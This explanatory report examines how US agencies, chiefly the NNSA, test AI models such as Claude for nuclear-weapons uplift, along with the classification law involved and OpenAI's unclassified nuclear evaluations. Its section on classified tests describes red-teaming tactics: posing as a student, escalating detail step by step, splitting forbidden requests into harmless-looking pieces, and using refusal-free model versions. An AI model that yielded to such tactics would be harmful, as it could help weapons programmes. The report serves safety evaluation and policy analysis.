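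The best evidence on the first deadline comes from budget documents and is mixed. In June 2025, four months after the deadline for building the testing capability, the Department of Energy asked Congress for money to "maintain" a repeatable method of judging how much AI might help a hostile country or group with nuclear weapons. The word "maintain" implies that some kind of testing system probably existed by then. The NNSA's Nuclear Threat Science programme was in charge of it. The department requested $190.5 million for that programme in 2026, up from $148 million, but the money also pays for experiments with nuclear materials and assessments of foreign weapons. The request does not give a separate amount for AI.

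Six months later the system still seems to have been slow. In December 2025 the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies replace old technology, began an investment in the NNSA. The fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* says one reason was that limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". The memorandum had called for rapid evaluation by February. The NNSA has to divide the $28.4 million between AI infrastructure, wildfire monitoring and software for assessing radiation emergencies. It also has to repay the full amount, according to FedScoop's *NNSA leans on TMF funds to make progress on Genesis Mission goals* (2025).

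This may exaggerate the problem, because an agency asking for money has a reason to stress what it lacks. The two documents are also compatible, since the NNSA could have had a sound method for testing models but too little computing equipment to apply it quickly.

By the April deadline, the NNSA had been red-teaming Claude for about a year, so it had examined a frontier model. Outsiders do not know whether it completed any evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model, whether it tested a fine-tuned version, or whether the department sent the President the assessment due in July 2025. The next assessment would have been due by July 2026, but Trump rescinded the memorandum a month earlier, so the requirement produced at most one.

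The Department of Energy still describes the job as its own. Its *AI*, an undated web page about the NNSA's uses of the technology, states that the department leads the government's nuclear and radiological testing of frontier models through the NNSA. In its 2027 budget request, the department again lists "timely evaluations" of these models as a priority, in almost the words Biden used. It plans to study open-source and proprietary models, and whether AI tools could defeat the current rules for protecting sensitive nuclear information.

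## Secret tests of Anthropic's Claude models

The NNSA's best-documented AI tests are of Anthropic's Claude models. Most of the public information comes from Anthropic, which has described the work in blog posts, statements to reporters and the technical reports it publishes with new models. An NNSA official has confirmed the testing but has not disclosed its results.

### When the tests began, and on which models

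Anthropic's August 2025 post on nuclear safeguards dates its partnership with the NNSA to April 2024, and the company told Axios that the first tests also took place that month. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, dates the partnership to February 2024. The most likely explanation is that the two sides reached an agreement in February and needed until April to get Claude running on a Top Secret system. However, the system card links to the August 2025 post where it gives the February date, so one of the dates could be a mistake. On either date, the work began at least six months before the 2024 memorandum asked for it.

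The NNSA started with Claude 3 Sonnet, which people had been using since Anthropic released it in March 2024. Sonnet was the middle model of three, so a reassuring result would not have ruled out a worse one for the stronger Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic was also selling. The pilot programme was due to run through February 2025, which gave the NNSA time to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, as well.

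The testing continued after the pilot's planned end. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff red-teamed Claude for a year, until about April 2025, before the two began developing safeguards together. Anthropic described the evaluations as continuing in August 2025 and still used the present tense for the partnership in February 2026. These later accounts mention only "Claude models" or "our AI models", so Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are the only tested models known by name.

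Anthropic describes the testers as NNSA staff. In its announcement of a science event with the national laboratories, it says the laboratories also took part in the evaluation. Their involvement makes sense because the weapon designers work there. Nobody has disclosed how many people took part or how many hours they spent.

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, helped prepare Claude for government use. The tests presumably took place in one of Amazon's data centres for Top Secret work, which have no connection to the public internet. The testers still may not have been allowed to type in secrets about weapon design, because the NNSA did not have an enterprise-wide cloud system for Secret/Restricted Data until June 2026. In 2024 the agency must have used a smaller approved system or kept such secrets out of the questions. If it kept them out, the testers could still have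 compared Claude's answers with what they knew.

### How a classified test works

Neither side has published its procedure, but the few details they have disclosed and the secrecy rules together give a fair idea of it.

For these tests, the government or its cloud provider installs a copy of Claude on an isolated system. Normally a user's question travels to the developer's servers, where the developer can read it. Weapon designers cannot use Claude that way, because their questions alone might reveal which problems they consider important. Anthropic employees can see what the testers type and what Claude writes only if they have a clearance and a reason to look.

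An isolated copy of Claude may also lack the misuse monitoring and web search available on Anthropic's own service. Testers might therefore get a dangerous answer that the monitoring would have caught, or miss one that Claude could have given only with web search. Outsiders don't know which of these features the NNSA's copy had.

Then experts with security clearances question the model. A tester might pose as a student and ask for a little more detail each time, or split a forbidden request into pieces that look harmless on their own. If Claude refuses, the tester can keep trying or ask the developer for a version without the refusals. Anthropic makes such versions, which it calls "helpful-only", and uses them in its own biology tests. It has not disclosed whether the NNSA received one.

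The experts then grade the answers, which is the step where their secret knowledge matters most. They look for answers that are correct, hard to find and useful to someone with a real weapons project.

A tester's grade for an answer can be as secret as the question. If a tester told Anthropic that Claude's eleventh answer was the dangerous one, everyone with access to the transcript would learn that a particular statement about nuclear weapons was true.

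The NNSA therefore has to remove most of the detail before it reports back. Anthropic says the agency shares "only high-level metrics and guidance." A metric might be the share of difficult questions that Claude answered usefully, and guidance might be advice to watch one type of request more closely. In 2025 the NNSA also gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development. The list was written at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and they used it to build the classifier.

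The secrecy makes problems hard to fix. A developer that learns only that its model did badly on some broad topic can't read the bad answers and train the model not to repeat them. It has to make the model more cautious about the whole topic, which may annoy reactor engineers and students. To find out whether the change worked, it has to send the new version back to the NNSA.

### What the company has kept to itself

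In November 2024, Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. It later offered its approach to building the classifier to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies. That would help other companies detect suspicious conversations, but not find out how much their own models knew. By February 2026, Anthropic's position was that it does not publish the test results.

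The NNSA withholds the details from Anthropic, and Anthropic withholds the high-level metrics from the public. Anthropic's reasons are harder to understand than the NNSA's, since the agency evidently thought the metrics safe enough to share with staff without clearances. But the government can also restrict unclassified information, and it may have done so here. There is also a decent argument for silence, because announcing that Claude had been surprisingly useful to people posing as bomb-makers would tell real bomb-makers that it could help them.

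The NNSA and Anthropic also haven't disclosed what result would have counted as bad, or whether any of Claude's answers contained Restricted Data. Evaluators can set a threshold before a test so that nobody can explain away a bad score, but it isn't publicly known whether the NNSA and Anthropic agreed on one.

Anthropic is much more open about biology. The Opus 4.6 system card devotes about a dozen pages to it. In one trial, twenty molecular biologists had up to 20 hours to plan unusual biological work, some with access to Claude and the others with only the internet. Those with Claude scored about twice as high, though the graders did not think any plan especially creative or likely to succeed. In another, experts wrote instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus. With Claude's help, their plans averaged 6.6 critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had decided that it could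 no longer rule out a serious danger if the average fell below 1.8.

Readers can dispute that threshold, which Anthropic had lowered from 4.5 after consulting experts, or object that twenty people is a small sample. They have no comparable details to assess for nuclear weapons. The NNSA could in principle run a similar exercise with written plans and cleared graders, and may already have done so.

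### How the system cards changed during 2026

The Opus 4.6 card of February 2026 covers radiological and nuclear risks in one paragraph. In it, Anthropic says that it does not run internal evaluations for either, that it relies instead on its partnership with the NNSA, and that the results "inform the co-development of targeted safety measures". The company does not say there that the NNSA tested Opus 4.6, or that the agency's findings affected the decision to release the model. The findings may have affected it, since Anthropic says elsewhere in the card that it considers outside assessments when deciding which safeguards a model needs.

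By contrast, the card gives the length of a government biology test. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had one week to red-team Opus 4.6. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026).

Anthropic's own danger thresholds covered nuclear weapons at the time. A model reached the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The higher threshold was for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources. Anthropic judged that its current models fell short of the higher threshold. All the detailed evidence it published for this judgment was about biology, so readers had to trust that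 the NNSA had found nothing to contradict the judgment.

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, replaced the heading "CBRN evaluations" (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) with "CB evaluations". Its table of contents has no entry for nuclear risk. The card was the first under the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risks. The two weapons thresholds it describes cover only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic calls the changes to its discussion of evaluations "relatively subtle", and its summary of them does not mention nuclear weapons.

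One other threshold might still cover them. It applies to AI that could do or greatly speed up the work of large teams of top researchers, in fields that include weapons development. A model that could run a nuclear design programme would presumably qualify, but one that only helped an amateur or saved a small state's engineers a year would not.

Anthropic did write in the April card that it had given the model to outside groups, "including government organizations", to evaluate four risks (cyber attacks, loss of control, CBRN and harmful manipulation), and that it took their results into account. This sounds like the NNSA, but the wording is too general to be sure. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI singles out the same four risks, so Anthropic may have been using the code's categories. In that case, a biology test alone would have been enough for it to write "CBRN".

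The later cards contain still less information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, summarises the tests under the scaling policy as covering chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment, meaning serious harm from a model acting against its developer's intentions. By 1 September, the general passage on outside testing in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 referred only to "external evaluators" and no longer mentioned government organisations or CBRN.

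The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, likewise assesses the model against the chemical and biological thresholds and gives no nuclear equivalent. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names two private organisations, Frontier Design and METR, as examples of outside testers. In October the company's summaries for two smaller models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, again dealt with chemical and biological weapons.

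Unlike its nuclear testing, Anthropic's chemical weapons testing expanded over the same months. In February the company ran no specific chemical or nuclear evaluations of its own. In April it had two chemical weapons experts red-team Mythos Preview, and by September at least three chemistry experts had rated Mythos 5.1. One of them considered the model a very weak assistant and gave it a score of zero.

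The new policy is enough to explain why nuclear risk disappeared from the headings. But Anthropic adopted it in February 2026, at almost the same time as President Trump's order to stop using the company's technology, which led to the contract review that Salem reported. The tests may have ended then, or they may have continued without being mentioned in the cards. If they ended, the loss was serious, because in February Anthropic had no nuclear tests of its own to replace them. The classifier is not a substitute, because it can flag a suspicious conversation but does not measure what Claude could contribute to one.

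### Testing a model and putting it to work

The Energy Department also uses Claude for ordinary science, which is easy to confuse with the testing because in both cases a government scientist may be asking Claude a hard technical question on a secure computer. An excellent answer is a cause for concern in a test for danger, even though such answers are the reason for buying Claude to help with experiments.

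Press coverage sometimes blurs testing Claude for risk with preparing it for use. In August 2025 Axios described the partnership with the NNSA as seeking ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments, which sounds like preparation for use. Anthropic described it as an assessment of nuclear proliferation risk. The partnership may have had both purposes from the start. In its announcement of the science event, Anthropic wrote that the Top Secret evaluation examined how language models might "contribute to or help to address" nuclear security risks. The event, at which laboratory scientists tried Claude on realistic research tasks, went "beyond security testing".

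Later agreements were mostly about using Claude. When Anthropic joined the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for using AI in science, the company offered researchers access to Claude and help from its engineers. Anthropic listed two past projects with the department: the nuclear classifier and the introduction of Claude at Lawrence Livermore. Livermore is a weapons laboratory, but Claude's introduction there doesn't show that anyone was testing whether the model was dangerous.

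The same caution applies to other developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deals worth up to $200 million each to use their models for military purposes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said the company would deploy models on the Pentagon's classified network. Scale AI has built a model for the defence sector from Llama, Meta's open-weight model. These are all arrangements for using AI rather than testing it. OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let the AI Safety Institute test its models for national security risks, but by then the Commerce and Energy departments were already arranging for Energy to lead on nuclear risks.

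The NNSA has probably tested other companies' models too. The Energy Department's budget request of March 2024 covered both open-source and commercial systems, and one company's products could hardly include both. The agency could have tested Llama without telling Meta, and the developer of a closed model would not have had to announce its cooperation. Anthropic claims to have been the first frontier developer to take part in such an evaluation, but does not claim to have been the only one.

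### How much a test by the NNSA proves

When the NNSA tested Claude, people who could recognise a dangerous answer spent time looking for one. This was useful because Anthropic's own staff could not have done it, but being tested does not mean that Claude passed.

The actions of the NNSA and Anthropic give some hints about the findings. After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA compiled a list of warning signs and checked Anthropic's classifier against it. It would have had less reason to do this if it had found Claude useless to a weapons project, although it might have had future models in mind. On the other hand, Anthropic kept selling Claude throughout. The NNSA had no power to stop it, but a company that had volunteered for the tests would probably have listened to an urgent warning. The findings were most likely somewhere in the very wide range between trivial and alarming.

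Test results that show no danger also go out of date faster than results that do, because newer models generally have more knowledge and better reasoning. If Claude 3 Sonnet gave dangerous answers in 2024, Opus 5.5 could very likely give them too, at least with its safeguards removed, but a lack of dangerous answers from Sonnet is hardly any evidence about Opus 5.5. Anthropic has already had this problem in biology. Opus 4.6 did so well on the automated tests for the higher threshold that most of them could no longer rule out that it had reached that threshold, and the company had to rely mainly on human experts.

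## The legal and practical problems of testing with classified knowledge

The NNSA gave Anthropic only broad findings about Claude, partly because the law largely prevented it from sharing more. The United States treats knowledge about nuclear weapons differently from its other secrets, and the rules date from a time when only people could write down a weapon design.

### Secret from birth

Most government secrets are classified because an official decided that releasing them would do damage. Restricted Data needs no such decision. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines it as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, except data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. The data don't have to come from the government. On this reading, a physicist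 who worked out a weapon design alone would have created a secret. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified".

The category goes back to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which continued the Manhattan Project's "comprehensive, rigid controls", according to *Security Classification of Information*, a history of US secrecy rules. Under *42 U.S.C. § 2162*, however, the government must keep reviewing which data it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security".

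The Energy Department's rule for applying the Act, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) in the Code of Federal Regulations, is less strict than the phrase "born secret" suggests. New information that fits the definition counts as classified until the department's Director of Classification makes a decision, but the Director cannot classify it if there is significant doubt about the need to do so. The Director must consider whether knowledgeable people already know the information, whether it would help terrorists or a foreign weapons programme, and whether publication would benefit the public. Detailed weapon designs are presumed classified, while basic physics, most information on civilian power reactors and the general effects of nuclear weapons are presumed unclassified.

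A separate provision covers information that private people generate without a government contract. Only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary can classify it. They must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision, and the department must then publish a notice, which need not reveal any details. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the idea that information can be secret from the moment it exists. A physicist working at home has arguably not created a secret until one of the two officials signs. The department could reply that the signature only confirms what the Act had already made true. Which view is right matters a great deal for a chatbot, because it writes far more answers in a day than two officials could read.

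In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) attached a five-year expiry date to the rule as part of President Trump's deregulation programme. The change was due to take effect on 13 July 2026 unless serious objections arrived first. Unless the Secretary extended the date, the procedures would lapse in 2031, but Restricted Data would still exist because the Act defines it.

### The Progressive case

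The government has gone to court only once to stop a publication on these grounds. In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, using interviews with scientists and publicly available material. The managing editor asked the Energy Department to check a copy for technical accuracy. Officials decided that a significant portion of the article was Secret Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

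Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, a column for the *New York Law Journal*, explained how unusual the government's theory was. The government had to show only that the article fitted the Act's definition and that the publishers had reason to believe, as the Act requires, that the data would be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. It did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or that Morland had obtained it through a leak.

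The magazine argued that any diligent reader could find the same material. Government lawyers accepted that some of it was public, but said the manuscript was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had published together. The physicist Hans Bethe supported the government, stating in an affidavit that the design concepts in the manuscript did not appear in the public literature.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted the government a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He did not think the magazine's article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people to build, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country "move faster" and avoid dead ends. This is an argument about uplift, though for governments rather than terrorists. Warren also reasoned that a wrong ruling against the magazine would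 do damage to press freedom that a later court could repair, while a wrong ruling against the government might contribute to a nuclear war.

A preliminary injunction lasts only until a full trial. In June, after a closed hearing, Warren refused a request to lift it. The magazine appealed, but the government dropped the case after other newspapers published the information, according to Middle Tennessee State University's reference work on the First Amendment. No appeals court ruled, so it remains unsettled whether the Constitution lets the government suppress something a private person assembled from public sources, and how much assembling turns public facts into a secret. The case also didn't decide whether anyone could go to prison for it, because the government had asked only to stop publication.

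Enforcing the secrecy also had a cost. By suing, the government told every foreign weapons programme that Morland had got something right.

### Whether a chatbot can write Restricted Data

A chatbot selects material from a mass of public text and puts it in order, much as Morland did. Princeton University researchers Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?*, based on the *Progressive* case, that a model explaining how to build a nuclear bomb "may well be" communicating Restricted Data, even if it had learned everything from public sources. They see "a high chance" of liability.

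They are probably right that such an answer could fit the definition, which makes no exception for machine-written text. Their claim that liability is likely is less convincing. The case they rely on ended in a preliminary ruling that binds no other court. The Act also punishes disclosure only by someone who intends to harm the United States or has reason to believe that the disclosure will harm it or give a foreign nation an advantage. A company that had trained its model to refuse such questions could plausibly deny both.

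Zhang and Henderson answer that Warren more or less inferred the publishers' state of mind from the harmfulness of the article. Prosecutors could also use a developer's own warnings as evidence. Zhang and Henderson quote one from October 2024, in which Anthropic wrote that models were "substantially closer" to posing real risks in areas including nuclear weapons. If a court accepted this argument, a company that had studied the danger and published its concerns would be easier to prosecute than one that had never studied it.

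It is also unclear who would be responsible. The rule's definition of a "person" includes individuals, companies, universities and foreign governments, but presumably not software. The most likely defendant is the company that runs the model and sends out the answer. A user who posted the answer online might also be disclosing it, though most users could not tell whether it was correct. The developer of an open-weight model may have published the parameters months earlier and not know that anyone has asked the question.

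Zhang and Henderson suggest that an open-weight model's parameters might themselves be born secret if the public can retrieve nuclear secrets from them. For a closed model with effective filters, only the outputs might be. They also raise the possibility of classifying only the parameters that hold the nuclear information. This would be very hard, because nobody can reliably identify the parameters behind a given answer. The model may also not store the answer but derive it from ordinary physics when someone asks, and classifying a model for what a user might derive from it would be much like classifying a university physics library.

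The classification of a model's answer may depend as much on where the model runs as on what it writes. An answer that Claude gives a customer is probably privately generated information, which only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify. If Claude wrote the same answer for a tester on an NNSA machine, it would be government information, and a trained official with the right classification guide could mark it Secret the same day.

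The Act may also limit what states can do. Zhang and Henderson discuss SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have made developers liable for mass casualties from nuclear and other weapons created with their models' help. Zhang and Henderson think the Act could override the nuclear part of such a law, because Congress may have reserved the subject for the federal government, which has so far relied on developers to volunteer for tests.

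They want the government to publish clear thresholds for when a model raises these legal questions, and guidance on how to test for them. At present a large developer can talk to officials privately, but a small one may not know whom to call. They also doubt that controlling information will work for much longer if ordinary people can use a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets. In that case the government might do better to focus on later steps, which presumably include access to plutonium and uranium. By contrast, *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal study of ways to restrict dangerous AI, treats the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research itself.

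### Secret questions and secret grades

The questions and the answer key are both likely to be classified, but the NNSA can keep them on an approved machine. The model's replies are harder to handle because nobody knows in advance what they will contain. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, testers must protect an unreviewed reply at the highest classification level it might warrant. They can keep it as a working paper for up to 180 days, but a trained classifier has to review it before it leaves the group that produced it. If a test produced 5,000 replies and each review took five minutes, one specialist would need more than 400 hours, or about ten weeks, to review them all.

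Sometimes no classification guide covers what the model wrote. The Director of Classification then has up to 90 days to decide, and the testers must treat the reply as at least Secret Restricted Data in the meantime. This could happen often, since a model can combine ideas in ways no one considered when writing the guides. The 2024 memorandum, which called for tests using Restricted Data, allowed 30 days for a whole evaluation.

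Testers can avoid most of these delays by using unclassified proxy questions, which cover related subjects whose answers are public. The developer can then see the questions, replies and grades, but the score is only indirect evidence of the model's ability in weapon design.

The rules also help explain why the NNSA keeps its grades private. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm the technical accuracy of anything in the open literature that they suspect is Restricted Data, because their comment could do more damage than the publication. *The Progressive*'s managing editor had asked for this kind of confirmation. A chatbot's reply may not count as open literature, but the same reasoning applies to grading it.

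In an invented example, a government keeps secret how long the royal foundry leaves a large bell in the mould to cool. An examiner who knows the secret asks a model how many days a two-tonne bell needs. The model answers nine, which is right, and its developer can read the answer. If the examiner marks it correct, the developer learns the secret, although the examiner never mentioned a number. Reporting only the wrong answers would not solve this, because the developer would notice that she had said nothing about this one. She has to withhold every grade, including those that would have been harmless.

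She could report a total instead, such as 14 correct out of 20. This usually protects the individual answers, but 20 out of 20 would confirm all of them. Repeated tests can leak answers too. Suppose the developer alters the model so that it says six days instead of nine and all its other answers stay the same. If the total falls to 13, the developer can work out that nine was right.

The examiner can make this harder by grading in broad bands, such as "few", "some" and "most", or by hiding the questions as well. But broad bands also hide small improvements, so a developer could spend a month making the model safer and still get the same grade.

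### What the developer cannot see

The NNSA has given Anthropic feedback on more than one model. Marina Favaro, who oversees national security policy at the company, said the agency had tested "successive Claude models" in its own secure cloud, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, a summary of a WIRED article. A developer can learn from such feedback whether a new version is better or worse than the last, but not which answers to fix.

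The NNSA's list of warning signs gave Anthropic's staff more information. But the NNSA can list only signs that are unclassified or releasable, which may exclude the most telling ones. Anthropic said the gap between a security agency and a private company was harder to bridge than the technical work. The company also had confidential material of its own, and did not want to hand over its users' conversations.

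A developer could get clearances for a few of its staff, who could then read the worst answers and see what had gone wrong, but they would still have trouble fixing it. Developers usually stop a model from answering a question by adding examples of that question, with suitable refusals, to its training data. If a cleared engineer did this on the company's ordinary computers, colleagues could see from the new examples which details the government considered important. The engineer could try to hide the real target among many similar questions. Otherwise, the company would have to make the model more cautious about the whole subject, which it could have done without clearing anyone.

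Clearances also restrict what people can say. A safety researcher without one can comment freely on whether a chatbot's nuclear answers look accurate, but a researcher with access to Restricted Data could break the rules by confirming that a published answer is correct. If a company gets clearances for its best nuclear specialists, the people most able to discuss the risk in public might no longer be free to do so.

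### Harmless facts that add up

A collection of public facts can be classified even when each fact is harmless on its own. The Code of Federal Regulations describes two ways this can happen. In "association", combining two or more unclassified facts in a particular way produces a classified statement. In "compilation", a large number of unclassified items becomes sensitive because of how they are selected or arranged, or how complete the collection is.

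The bell foundry's secret could get out by association. Its public calendar might record that the founders poured the metal on 3 March, and a local newspaper might print a photograph of them digging out the bell on 12 March. Neither fact is secret, but anyone who has both can work out how long the bell stayed in the ground.

The problem is more serious for chatbots than for most documents because chatbots are good at this kind of work. A grader who reads an answer sentence by sentence might approve every sentence and miss that, in that order, they form a useful plan. A user could also spread the questions over several conversations, each of which looks like coursework.

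The best remedy is probably for experts to judge whole conversations, and to judge related ones together. This takes longer than marking single answers, and experts may disagree about when a collection of facts becomes sensitive, because the rule doesn't specify how many facts or how much detail it takes. Redaction doesn't help much. When a document is classified by compilation, officials don't mark individual passages as secret, because the sensitivity comes from the combination. An NNSA reviewer therefore couldn't black out a few lines and send the rest of the transcript to the developer.

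Compilation affects the test questions as well. Each question in a set of several hundred might be harmless, while the whole set shows which subjects the government's experts think are worth asking about. The NNSA could share a small sample, or mix in questions that don't matter, but the developer would then know less about what to fix.

### Models trained on secrets

Asking a model a classified question doesn't normally change its parameters, so the model keeps nothing from the classified conversation once testers delete it. Fine-tuning does change the parameters, so if testers train a copy on Restricted Data, a user may later be able to extract some of it, even if the testers only wanted to improve the model's general skill.

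That copy is then probably classified itself, because the Code of Federal Regulations defines classified matter as anything physical or electronic that "contains or reveals" classified information. Restricted Data is never declassified automatically with age. Officials review a document line by line when asked to declassify it, but they could not review billions of parameters that way. The copy has to stay on approved machines until someone destroys it, and the developer can't have it back, even though it is mostly the developer's own intellectual property.

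Testers can keep a fine-tuned copy of a model unclassified by training it only on public material, but they may then underestimate how much the model could help a government with its own weapon scientists. To measure that, they can train a copy on classified material and destroy it after the test, but they will have to train another copy when the next model comes out.

Bringing commercial AI into the weapons laboratories also creates a security risk. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that an intruder looking for a company's AI secrets might also find intelligence about "nuclear-adjacent capabilities". The classified weapons networks are physically separate from the internet, but some of the computers that researchers use to prepare data and train models are less protected. This is a stronger argument against putting AI development next to weapons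 work than against testing a finished model on an isolated machine, although the model still has to be transferred to that machine.

### Checking the results and finding the people

When an AI company publishes the questions, prompts and scores from a test, other researchers can repeat it, and they sometimes find that the answer key was wrong or that a small change of wording changes the score. Outsiders can't do this for a classified test of an AI model's nuclear knowledge, because they would need the questions, the model as the NNSA tested it, and the experts' grades.

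The rules offer some protection against abuse. Officials may not classify information as Restricted Data to hide an error or prevent embarrassment, and employees with access can challenge a classification without fear of punishment. Members of the public can propose information for declassification, but they have to know enough about it to describe it. The department can refuse to confirm or deny that it has a record if the record's existence is classified.

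The NNSA could have a second team of cleared experts, perhaps at another weapons laboratory, repeat the test without seeing the first team's grades. This would catch careless grading, and the agency could publish how often the two teams agreed without revealing any questions. It would also take twice as much of the experts' time, and both teams would still work for the same agency. The NNSA could also write an unclassified report and put the secrets in a classified addendum, as the rules recommend when officials want the public to see as much as possible. For a nuclear test, the public part might describe the method but include almost nothing about the results.

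All of these remedies need people with clearances who understand both nuclear weapons and AI models. A weapon designer can recognise a dangerous answer but may not know how to get past a refusal, or whether a poor score came from a badly configured model. An AI engineer may know how to do both but not recognise a dangerous answer. Even the officials who decide whether a transcript contains Restricted Data are allowed to do so only in subjects where they have expertise, and they must repeat their training every two years.

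Having a weapons designer and an AI engineer work together is probably the best use of the NNSA's staff, but the engineer still needs a clearance. In the 2024 memorandum, Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to revise their hiring policies and use faster clearance procedures "as appropriate" to make up for the government's shortage of AI talent. Faster vetting gives investigators less time to find reasons to deny a clearance. It also doesn't change pay or help recruit engineers who would rather publish their work.

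## Tests that use only unclassified questions

A developer with no access to classified information can still test its model on the large part of nuclear science that is public. OpenAI had done this with several models by early 2025 and published the results. Models have improved much since then, so the scores are out of date, but the methods still show how much a test can measure with only unclassified questions.

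### OpenAI's question sets

Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote two sets of multiple-choice questions for OpenAI. The first has 222 questions on nuclear engineering, emphasizing subjects that matter for proliferation, such as enrichment and the theft of nuclear material. The second has 87 harder questions that require calculation, connections between fields, or tacit knowledge, which specialists learn on the job and rarely write down.

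OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from January 2025, reports that o3-mini did about as well as the earlier model o1 on the first set and about 10 points worse on the second. The best scores came a month later from deep research, a system that searches the web in many steps and writes up what it finds. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* lists its scores as 77 percent on the first set and 74 percent on the second.

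OpenAI kept the questions off the internet because a model that can search may find the answers instead of working them out. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* reports that the model's success rate on university-level hacking puzzles fell from 57 percent to 39 percent when the company excluded attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions online. Because the nuclear questions are private, outsiders cannot check whether they are any good.

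The nuclear scores are also hard to interpret because OpenAI gives no human score to compare them with. By contrast, for a test of tacit knowledge in biology, it reported that experts working to a consensus scored 80 percent and the 80th-percentile expert scored 63 percent, so deep research, at about 70 percent, did better than most individual experts. Readers can't tell from the published results whether 74 percent on the harder nuclear set is better or worse than a nuclear engineer would do.

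A single total also doesn't show which questions the model got right. OpenAI says the 87 questions cover nine topics, though its list has ten entries. Eight of these concern radioactive material, sabotage or evading detectors, and only two, enrichment and improvised nuclear devices, are directly about making a nuclear weapon. If the questions are spread evenly, about 17 are on those two topics. Deep research scored 74 percent, which means it got about 23 questions wrong, so it could have failed every question on making a nuclear weapon or passed them all.

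### Conversations with experts

For o3-mini, OpenAI added a test without fixed questions. Ten radiological and nuclear experts, recruited by Scale AI, talked to a version of the model that hadn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests. They looked for ways it could help someone create a weapon and rated each conversation on OpenAI's risk scale. Of 123 conversations, they rated 61 Low, 54 Medium and 8 High.

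The eight High ratings mattered because OpenAI's rules at the time barred it from releasing a model that still rated above Medium with its safeguards in place. Other experts then reviewed the eight conversations and lowered every rating to Medium or Low. They may well have been right, but OpenAI reports no second review of the conversations rated Low, so second opinions could apparently only lower the ratings. When OpenAI gave the same prompts to the version it planned to release, that version mostly refused, and all its responses were rated Low.

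OpenAI concluded that the released version of o3-mini could not meaningfully help anyone develop radiological or nuclear weapons, but added that this judgement was "limited by what we can test". It had used no classified information or Restricted Data, and wrote that a comprehensive evaluation "will require collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy". It repeated both points about deep research.

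The statement is candid, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence. It concerns a model with working refusals, and experts had rated 44 percent of their conversations with the unrestricted version Medium. In biology, OpenAI used Medium for a model that could help experts plan to reproduce a known threat. The company also treats its test results as lower bounds, since better prompting or more tools might have revealed more capability, so the results are poor evidence that a model can't do something. OpenAI had another argument, that nuclear material and the equipment to make it are expensive, tightly controlled and hard to hide. This is a reason to think a weapon is difficult to build however capable the model is, but the questions did not test it.

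### From a tracked risk to a research topic

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's set of voluntary rules for dealing with the most severe risks from its models. The first version had four "tracked" categories, one of which covered chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The revision of 15 April 2025, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), kept chemical and biological threats on the tracked list and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a new list of "research" categories.

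OpenAI tests every major new model for tracked risks, sets thresholds for those risks, and promises to publish the test results. For a research category, it promises only to keep working out how the harm could happen, develop better ways of measuring it, and share summaries "where feasible". It still trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons, and tests whether they do.

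OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for AI to cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, it must be something people could not already cause with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI does not specify which criterion nuclear weapons fail, though it is almost certainly not severity. Its explanation points mainly to measurement. OpenAI says that the information needed for a working weapon is extensive and classified, that material and equipment are further barriers, and that nobody can fully study the subject "outside a classified context".

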